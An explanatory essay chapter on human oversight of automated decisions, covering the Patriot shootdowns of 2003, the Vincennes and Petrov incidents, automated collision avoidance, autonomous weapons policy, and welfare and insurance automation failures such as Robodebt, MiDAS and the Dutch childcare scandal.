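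The two studies differ more in what they compared than in the roles they examined. Feier's group compared delegating a task with doing it oneself, while Nyilasy's compared an AI partner with a human one. Someone who had processed the loans alone would presumably carry all 100 points of responsibility. By the first study's figures, adding an AI lowers this to about 48 and adding a colleague lowers it to about 41. The AI therefore reduces the person's responsibility, but by less than a colleague does. This agrees with the Zurich experiment, in which delegating to a die shifted some of the blame, but less than delegating to another player did.

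Hüholt and Szech found that delegating went with a larger drop in people's sense of their own responsibility when the delegate was an AI than when it was a person. But their figures imply that those who delegated felt about equally responsible in either case, averaging 3.13 out of 5 with an AI and 3.21 with a person. Most of the extra drop comes from people who kept the decision, who felt more responsible after turning down an AI (4.13) than after turning down a person (3.97). People also chose whether to delegate, so those who did may have felt less responsible from the start.

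The differences between the tasks probably matter too. In the loan scenarios, the team had clearly done something wrong, and the employee never chose to delegate anything. Participants in the charity task could choose whether to delegate, and neither option was a mistake. People who blame an employee for failing to control an AI may not blame someone for letting an AI choose between two good causes.

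Advice to be selfish can partly excuse a selfish choice, whether the advice comes from a person or an AI. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), 633 Americans judged people who kept a sum of money instead of sharing it with a charity. The judges could spend up to 20 of their own points to reduce a selfish person's pay. They spent an average of 5.41 points if that person had received no advice, 4.35 if another person had advised them to be selfish, and 4.33 if an AI had.

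When the same judges used a slider to divide responsibility between the adviser and the person who followed the advice, they gave slightly less to an AI that had recommended selfishness (35.7 out of 100) than to a human who had (37.8), which left slightly more for the person advised. Nyilasy and colleagues found a much stronger version of the same pattern. On a slider, any responsibility that people won't assign to a machine has to go to the human, so some of the extra blame for the bank employee may only reflect a reluctance to blame software.

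## Decisions with only seconds to act

A doctor can usually spend a few minutes deciding on a dose, but an air-defence crew may have far less time. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a FROG-7, a short-range Iraqi rocket, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. A Patriot officer told US Air Forces Central that operators may have as little as 30 seconds to decide whether to fire.

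With deadlines like these, a rocket can land before a slow crew approves the shot. Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires approval, while its automatic mode gives the crew only a veto. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed it against Scud missiles that came too fast for people to control each step.

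As with the dosing pump, a veto is little use when checking takes longer than the time available. An operator with no time to ask headquarters about friendly aircraft has little to check the computer's label against, because that label is almost all they know about the target.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their radar for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a signal to check whether the aircraft was friendly but received no reply. They fired, and the missile killed both of the Tornado's crew.

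The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the RAF inquiry's findings. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq, and a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the identification methods coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

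The inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the aircraft as friendly. Waiting would probably have worked too, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew faced a one-minute deadline only because the computer had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a threat.

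The exact time the crews had is hard to establish. Cummings (2006), citing an Army briefing in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, writes that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The British inquiry reports that the crew that attacked the Tornado had about one minute to decide. The figures may measure different periods, perhaps the final countdown and the whole time since the target appeared. It is also unclear whether this crew failed to stop a shot or ordered one. Hawley blames the use of automatic mode, while the British summary describes the crew launching the missile.

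After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In effect, firing again required a person's approval, not just the absence of a veto. This safeguard failed on 2 April.

By Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at the battalion's command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. If this is right, nobody at the command centre chose to fire, because the officer gave the order thinking that decision was still to come.

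The official version differs slightly from Hawley's. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's conclusion that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, that their agreement made them more confident, and that the centre then ordered the launch. But in the wording quoted by NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which is compatible with Hawley's version. In either case, the agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can easily make the same mistake.

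The Defense Science Board (2005) noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. The Board also found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. If it failed on 5% of flights (an invented figure), about 2,000 friendly flights would have sent no reply, compared with nine missiles, so a missing reply alone would be almost no evidence that a target was hostile.

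Automatic operation also did what the Army wanted. The Board counted eight of the nine engagements against missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. But two of the eleven targets were friendly aircraft, and three airmen died.

The Board asked for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links to higher headquarters and software that classifies aircraft better. Hawley adds that the Army began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications but did not lengthen training much, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

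The most drastic change came straight after the second shootdown, when the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for each shot. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval. Iraq happened to fire no more of them, so the effects of such a delay remain unknown.

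The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. Central Command disciplined nobody for either incident, although an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order on 2 April. Hawley thought the recommendation unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

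### An accurate system and a mistaken crew

Mistakes also happen when people identify aircraft themselves, as the Patriot cases might suggest they should. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner but left the crew to identify it. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that the data Aegis collected were accurate.

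One sailor saw an identification code that Iranian F-14 fighters were using, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The sailor had left the equipment set to the area around the airport, which the military also used, so it may have picked up a different aircraft there. When the airliner was between 15 and 12 miles away, another crew member began reporting that it was descending, although it was climbing. It was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Three other people also believed the aircraft was descending, but the investigation couldn't establish whether they had concluded this independently.

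Cummings blames the display, which did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. The crew had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change themselves during a battle. Crowe recommended showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and putting the vital data on the large screen so that officers didn't have to look back and forth. These recommendations change the analysis but leave the selection to the captain. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy would modify its displays and give operators psychological tests.

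Crowe doubted that the altitude error was decisive. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats, had less than five minutes to decide, and faced an aircraft that was flying towards the ship and ignoring warnings. The aircraft could have attacked even from its true altitude. But Crowe was hardly neutral. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor, when it was climbing and inside it.

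If Crowe was right that correct information would not have changed the decision, the captain was close to applying a fixed rule: fire at any unidentified aircraft that keeps coming and doesn't answer. A computer could apply that rule just as well. Having a person choose is a safeguard only if the person could learn something in time that would change the choice.

### Pulling up and braking

The strongest case for letting a machine act by itself comes from aircraft and cars. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over and pulls the aircraft up. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit describes an F-16 trainee who passed out from the force of acceleration and survived because the system took over. The trainee, being unconscious, could not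 have approved the maneuver. A conscious pilot can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) gives the total saved as 12 F-16s and three F-22s. These counts involve judgment, because nobody can repeat the flight without the software. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, considered only one of the three F-22 cases a definite save. Even so, the F-16 cases alone are a strong argument for the system.

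The potential benefit is larger. Flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). The system can prevent 98% of these deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Together, the figures imply that it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths, though the 98% figure comes from a laboratory that helped develop the system.

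Automatic emergency braking does a similar job in cars. It usually warns the driver first, then brakes if the driver doesn't react. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, found that cars with both the warning and the braking had about half as many crashes into the vehicle in front as cars without them. This is better evidence than a list of saves because it compares crash rates. In 2024 the US road-safety regulator adopted a rule requiring such braking on new cars, which it estimated would save at least 360 lives a year. However, the Institute found that systems designed to detect pedestrians made no difference on unlit roads at night.

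These decisions suit a machine because almost everyone involved wants to avoid a crash, so the software doesn't have to weigh one person's interests against another's. The machine also takes only a narrow action, such as pulling the aircraft up or braking the car, and then the person takes over again. When the machine is wrong, the usual result is an unnecessary climb or a sudden stop.

That default can cause harm, because a car that brakes for no reason can be hit from behind. In 2022, the US regulator opened an investigation of some Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. Designers can reduce the problem by making the machine wait until it has to act. Air Combat Command's rule is that the Air Force's system should activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground, which leaves the pilot in control until then.

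Patriot's automatic mode shares only some of these features. Everyone on the crew's side wants to stop missiles, and launching an interceptor is a narrow action, but a mistake kills people and is irreversible. Hawley still defends using automatic mode against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because the salvo could overwhelm operators who tried to control each shot. This seems right when there are few friendly aircraft and the incoming objects are almost certainly missiles. The same setting may not be suitable an hour later, when the only things in the sky are aircraft returning home.

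### Nuclear launch and the value of reluctance

The decision to launch nuclear weapons fails the test more badly than any other, because its default would be a catastrophe. But a country may also have only minutes to launch its missiles before incoming ones destroy them.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. As Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None*, Soviet forces had shot down an airliner that strayed into their airspace three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the Soviet Union feared retaliation. Oko went on to report four more launches, and the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

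Petrov later explained that a real first strike would probably involve far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new, and that ground radar had not confirmed the attack. He used knowledge that came from outside the warning system and that the Patriot crews largely lacked. He also admitted that he had been far from certain.

Petrov had no power to launch anything, although people often describe him as having refused to. His job was to judge the warning and pass it on, which is analysis of information, not selection. Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if his report had been different. They might have waited for radar, or they might have had too little time to. Much of the story also rests on what Petrov recalled years later. It is still safe to conclude that the machine gave a false warning with high confidence, and that a person with reason to doubt it stopped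 the error from going further.

The Soviet Union was meanwhile building Perimeter, a system intended to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Most of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officers and designers, especially Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on nuclear command systems, and from the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. By their accounts, leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors would monitor for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system would check whether communications with the leadership still worked. If it detected explosions and contact with the leadership was lost, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could then launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

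On this description, Perimeter was only partly automatic, unlike the doomsday machine of popular accounts. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system, but the version that went into service in the mid-1980s kept people in the bunker. A commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed. No reliable public evidence shows how it works now, or whether the officers still have a real choice.

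Those officers might refuse, and people disagree about whether that is a weakness. Deterrence depends on the enemy expecting retaliation. If officers may be unwilling to kill millions of people once their own country is destroyed, an enemy might gamble on a first strike. With an automatic system, the enemy could not count on officers refusing.

Deterrence doesn't need certainty. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the officers would refuse a genuine order. An attacker would still face an 80% chance of destruction, which should deter almost anyone who would be deterred by certain destruction. The officers' reluctance might also stop a false alarm from starting a war. So a moderate chance of refusal probably weakens deterrence only a little and adds a good deal of safety. This argument is weaker if an enemy thinks refusal is nearly certain, or believes it can kill everyone able to give the order.

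Yarynich defended Perimeter for a different reason. A leader who trusts that retaliation will happen anyway has less need to launch on an uncertain warning, and can wait to see whether the missiles are real. This is a serious argument for automating part of the process, because it gives people more time to make the most important decision. But the argument requires that Perimeter never mistake an accident or a broken cable for an attack. Perimeter also can't deter an enemy who hasn't heard of it, and the Soviet Union kept it secret.

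In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was the first of its kind between the United States and China, but it set up no inspections and did not define control. A president who approved a launch within a few minutes, based on a computer's warning, would still comply with it. The statement would therefore rule out a fully automatic Perimeter, but not a launch ordered by people after an officer believed a false alarm like the one in 1983.

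### Autonomous weapons and AI that proposes targets

The rules for other weapons are looser. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allows weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each one, although senior officials must review many new weapons of this kind.

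Such weapons are not new. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the US advocacy group ARI, lists Patriot, Aegis, the Phalanx gun that defends ships, and Harpy-type munitions that circle until they find a target. Hawley's experience suggests that a general requirement for human control achieves little by itself. For about 20 years, air-defence systems operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined, and officials considered it met if somebody was sitting at the console. ARI wants certification before the military awards a contract, because a weapon's design largely determines whether anyone can oversee it in use.

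Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. The talks require consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In late 2025, more than 150 countries supported a General Assembly resolution urging progress towards an agreement, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

Armed forces have begun to use AI to propose targets for people to approve, and some of this use is public. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Maven, software from the US company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and can help identify targets. In March 2026, while US forces were striking Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said that they were using AI tools to sift through data, and that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot. Neither statement included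 figures on how often people reject what the AI proposes.

The most detailed claims about how closely people check a computer's recommendations before approving them remain allegations. Israel's military has acknowledged using a system called the Gospel to help produce targets in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said another system, Lavender, marked individuals as suspected militants. They said reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man, and that the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The military denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts examined each target independently. In May 2025 Microsoft confirmed that it had supplied Israel's defence ministry with cloud and AI services,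 but said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to harm people in Gaza.

If the officers' account is accurate, the review would have been short because the list was long. A Patriot crew is short of time because a missile may be on its way, but a suspect's name could have waited an hour for a proper check. Reviewing 1,000 names takes one person about five and a half hours at 20 seconds each and more than 40 working days at 20 minutes each.

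## Decisions made about thousands of people

Benefit offices, tax authorities and insurers often have more cases than their staff can read, so many let software pick out the ones that need action. This usually starts with *data matching*, comparing two sets of records about the same person, such as the income they reported to the benefits office and the income their employer reported to the tax office. If the records differ by more than a set amount, or if a risk score built from many such facts is too high, the software sends a letter. Anyone who doesn't answer in time, or whose answer doesn't satisfy the office, gets a debt or has their claim refused.

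This works like the veto window on the dosing pump, except that the person harmed by the decision has to object, rather than a trained member of staff. That person may never have received the letter and has to find the evidence themselves. Ji notes that research on human oversight mostly examines the judgment of the professional who uses a system, and pays less attention to whether the people affected can question the result.

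### Why most of the people flagged can be innocent

Suppose an office pays benefits to 100,000 people and has overpaid 2% of them. Its software flags 90% of the overpaid people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Not overpaid | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,700 people flagged, 4,900 (73%) have done nothing wrong. There are 49 correctly paid claimants for each overpaid one, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the overpayments do. Yet the software is right about 94.9% of all claimants, and the office could truthfully advertise that figure. (Software that never flagged anyone would be right about 98% of them.)

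With a stricter threshold, the software might flag only 60% of overpaid people and 1% of the rest, producing 1,200 correct flags and 980 wrong ones. The share of wrong flags would fall to 45%, but the office would miss 800 overpayments instead of 200.

The harm done by wrong flags depends on what happens next. If staff check each file before contacting anyone, a wrong flag mostly wastes their time. If flagged people are charged a debt unless they disprove it, many innocent people will owe money. Suppose 40% of the people flagged reply, and every innocent person who replies clears their name. The 60% who don't reply still include 2,940 innocent people, who are all charged a false debt.

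Checking the files first may cost little compared with the money recovered. At one hour per file and 60 dollars per hour, checking all 6,700 would cost 402,000 dollars. If the average overpayment is 1,500 dollars, the office could recover up to 2.7 million dollars. If the average is only 200 dollars, it could recover at most 360,000, and pursuing these debts would lose money. Issuing debts automatically can make the second case look profitable, because the claimants do the checking. If each of the 4,900 innocent people spent five hours looking for old payslips, they would do 24,500 hours of work that the office's budget doesn't include.

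### Robodebt

Australia's government ran a system of this kind, which became known as Robodebt, from 2015 to 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated how it came about, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the inquiry's overview.

The welfare agency had been matching its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, got details from the employer. Under Robodebt, the agency planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, with minimal staff involvement. The government expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

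By law, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned each fortnight. But the tax data often gave only a total for the year, so the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights. Peter Whiteford, who analysed welfare data for the Commission, explains in Austaxpolicy how this affected Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court. Amato had worked full-time for the first half of the tax year, then stopped to study, and had claimed a student payment only in the second half.

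The table uses simplified amounts and a simplified benefit rule to show the error for someone with a similar history. This person earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the last 13, when they receive a benefit of A$440 a fortnight. Under the rule, they can earn A$400 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and they lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

| For each fortnight on benefits | Actual income | Averaged income |
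|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$440 | A$140 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$300 |
| Apparent debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$3,900 |

The person owes nothing, but the agency demands A$3,900, or A$4,290 with its 10% penalty. The tax data are correct, the person reported their income honestly, and the software divided correctly. The mistake is the assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight. Whiteford found that this was true of fewer than 3% of people with earnings on youth payments, and of 5% to 10% of those on parenting payments.

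*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), a court judgment on the scheme, describes how a discrepancy led to a debt. The system automatically sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update their income by a certain date. If they didn't reply or didn't send enough evidence, it assumed they had misreported their income and that the averaged figures were correct.

In the pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact, so the agency had good reason to expect that most debts would arise by default. Many people who did reply confirmed the annual figure in the letter because it was correct, and nobody warned them that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, the agency had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

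Contesting a debt was hard. People needed payslips from as long as five years earlier, although the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. The agency's debt notices didn't explain the calculation. The agency left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online, and staff had orders to direct callers to the website. The online system worked so badly that the agency eventually had to bring in many temporary workers to deal with enquiries, which used up some of the savings.

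In 2014, government lawyers warned officials that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected averaging as proof of a debt in about 29 cases. The agency corrected those debts but kept using averaging, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. So a right of appeal can help the people who use it without protecting anyone else from the same error.

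An outside review didn't stop the scheme either. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Officials cited this report for years as proof that Robodebt was legal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that review, and that another had misled a second department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared. It found no corrupt conduct by the four other people it investigated.

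The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. It agreed to refund the money and cancel the debts, and paid another A$112 million in a 2021 settlement. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt* cites the Royal Commission's conclusion that the scheme had a net cost of A$565 million.

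Documents revealed through the Royal Commission then led to a second settlement. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved up to A$548.5 million more in June 2026, of which A$475 million is for compensation. Most eligible people can choose either a fixed payment, which is A$1,000 or A$1,750 depending on their case, or an individual assessment of their losses. Some deaths had been connected to the debts, and people who developed a psychiatric illness after losing someone close to them this way can also claim. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

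### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, the US state of Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. It compared claims with employers' records and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records didn't match. People had ten days to answer, and failing to answer could lead to a finding of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming benefits. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest.

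MiDAS also made a mistake much like Robodebt's, by spreading the wages employers reported for a quarter evenly across its weeks. It went further than Robodebt by concluding that people had committed fraud. Records can show that two figures differ, but fraud requires intent, and a missed questionnaire is very poor evidence of intent.

The state later reviewed its fraud findings from those two years and found that 85% of the 40,195 made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff played some part. The staff probably prevented some errors, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Even so, a process in which 44% of fraud findings are wrong is very bad. Staff who start from a computer's accusation may be prone to automation bias, and some may have had little chance to investigate.

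Michigan stopped letting software alone make fraud findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. Some of the people it had accused had already filed for bankruptcy. Michigan agreed to pay another $20 million in 2022, after the state's supreme court ruled that people could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used software in a more limited way, to select whom to investigate. From 2013, a model that learned from past cases gave applications for childcare benefit a risk score. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores and decided whether the parents had to repay anything. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff weren't told why an application had received a high score.

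The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the country's data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory. Using nationality this way also made the results look more convincing than they were, because officials who investigate one group more often will find more mistakes in that group even when everyone makes mistakes at the same rate.

The size of the debts came from the tax authority's strict reading of the law, not from the model. A parent who couldn't prove a small part of their childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit. For example, someone missing proof of a €200 payment might owe €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, some of whom lost their homes, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. It offered recognised victims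 at least €30,000 each and cancelled many of their debts, but many parents were still waiting for full compensation in 2025.

### Faulty rules and faulty predictions

More accurate software would have helped in some of these cases but not others. In the example with 100,000 claimants, better predictions would mean fewer false accusations. Robodebt applied a rule that conflicted with the law and made no predictions, so faster or more reliable software would only have applied that rule to more people. Much of the harm in the Dutch case also came from a rule. A model that perfectly identified parents with missing paperwork could have made things worse, because more families would have had to repay everything.

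Software can also predict the wrong thing accurately. A 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted the cost of each patient's care and used that as a measure of need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer's team calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program predicted costs well, but its designers had made a poor choice of what to predict. Ji is referring to this kind of choice in describing how need "becomes a predicted cost".

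These faults call for different checks. A careful reader can spot a faulty rule like averaging from a single case if the office explains its decision. Finding out whether a model treats one group worse usually takes data on thousands of people, which no claimant has. The Royal Commission recommended both kinds of check. It said agencies should explain automated decisions in plain language and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government should consider creating a body to audit such systems. It also recommended that the welfare agency generally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, which would reduce the harm from errors whatever their cause.

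### Automated refusals of health insurance

American health insurers also use software to help decide which treatments to pay for. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna. PxDx checked whether a test or treatment was on the company's list for the patient's diagnosis, and sent mismatches to company doctors, who could refuse payment. According to internal records, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

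At that rate, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors could sign off on 50 at a time in about ten seconds. Cigna replied that the software was simple, that it helped pay doctors faster, and that the reviews happened after treatment, so they didn't stop anyone from getting care. But a patient might still have to pay the bill.

A quick review is enough when a plan plainly excludes a test for everyone, because the doctor would add nothing by reading the patient's file. But whether a treatment is medically necessary often depends on details of the case that a list of diagnoses leaves out. Nobody can weigh those details in 1.2 seconds, so in such cases the doctor is only signing a decision the software made.

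A lawsuit filed in November 2023 concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used these estimates to stop paying for nursing care that patients' own doctors thought necessary. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that more than 90% of those appeals succeeded. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to make coverage decisions.

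If these figures are right, only two people out of every 1,000 refused would have appealed, and they may have had unusually strong cases, so the 90% figure is very weak evidence about the other 998 refusals. Broader data have the same limitation. The health-policy organisation KFF counted 3.2 million refusals of advance approval in 2023 by the private plans that provide Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people. Patients or doctors appealed 11.7% of them, and insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of those. So about one refusal in ten turned out to be at least partly wrong, and nobody knows how many of the rest were. An insurer could find out by having independent doctors check a random sample.

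The courts have not decided whether these allegations are true. In early 2025, federal judges let parts of the lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Cigna go ahead, including a claim that UnitedHealth broke its contracts with patients.

Lawmakers have acted faster than the courts. Since 2024, private Medicare plans have had to consider each patient's circumstances and can't refuse care based on an algorithm alone. In California, only a licensed clinician has been allowed to refuse care on grounds of medical necessity since January 2025, and Arizona passed a similar law that was due to take effect in July 2026. Under a federal rule that took effect in January 2026, many insurers must give a specific reason when they refuse advance approval. This makes appeals easier, because patients know what they have to disprove.

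But in the same month, the federal government began a trial in six states in which technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare. A clinician has to make the decision to refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the money their reviews save, so they have a reason to refuse too many. Requiring a clinician may not prevent that, since doctors also signed Cigna's refusals.

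### What automation does well

People can be very inconsistent, which is a reason not to return to deciding everything by hand. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that Colombian asylum seekers at Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. Software that applies one rule to everyone would remove that kind of luck, but when the rule is wrong, it is wrong for everyone it covers. An incompetent official might ruin a few hundred cases, while Robodebt produced false or unproven debts for hundreds of thousands of people.

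Speed can also help claimants. American schools use data matching to find children whose families receive food assistance, and give them free meals without a separate application. Robodebt also used data matching, but with the opposite default. In the school program, a child gets lunch even if the family does nothing, and a wrong match usually means that a child who didn't qualify gets some free meals. So it makes sense to let software approve benefits automatically in clear cases, but require a person to investigate before taking money away.

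Automated decisions are also easier to audit in principle. Investigators can rerun old cases, change one fact and see whether the result changes, which they can't do with an official's memory. Obermeyer's team could measure the bias in the health program because it had the scores and the patients' records. But somebody has to have access to the data and be willing to act on what they find; averaging lasted four years even though it was simple enough to explain in a sentence.

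### A better diagnosis and the choice of treatment

The strongest reason to automate is that software may be more accurate, and there is now impressive evidence of this in medicine. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians using reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

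These differences are large and would be hard to explain away entirely. The comparison was somewhat unfair to doctors, because the physicians tested were generalists working alone, and hospitals usually give such hard cases to specialists or teams. But many patients can't easily see a specialist, and for them a generalist may be the realistic alternative. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better, and that a hospital study is planned.

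The journal's cases are also unusual because they are all difficult puzzles with known answers. In an ordinary clinic, most people with a headache have nothing serious. As with the benefit claimants, a system that wrongly suspects a rare disease in even 1% of healthy patients could produce more false alarms than correct diagnoses. Neither the 83% score nor the score on emergency cases measures false alarms among healthy people, though the emergency score is more relevant to everyday medicine.

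If the system does prove just as accurate with real patients, it would be reasonable to rely on it for the diagnosis. But choosing a treatment, like choosing a dose of gentamicin, also depends on how much each outcome matters to the patient. Two 80-year-olds might have the same slow-growing cancer, correctly identified by the software. Surgery carries a 4% risk of death within a month but raises the chance of being alive in five years from 60% to 70%. It would be sensible for a patient who wants as many years as possible to have the operation, and for one who wants above all to be at a granddaughter's wedding in three weeks to wait.

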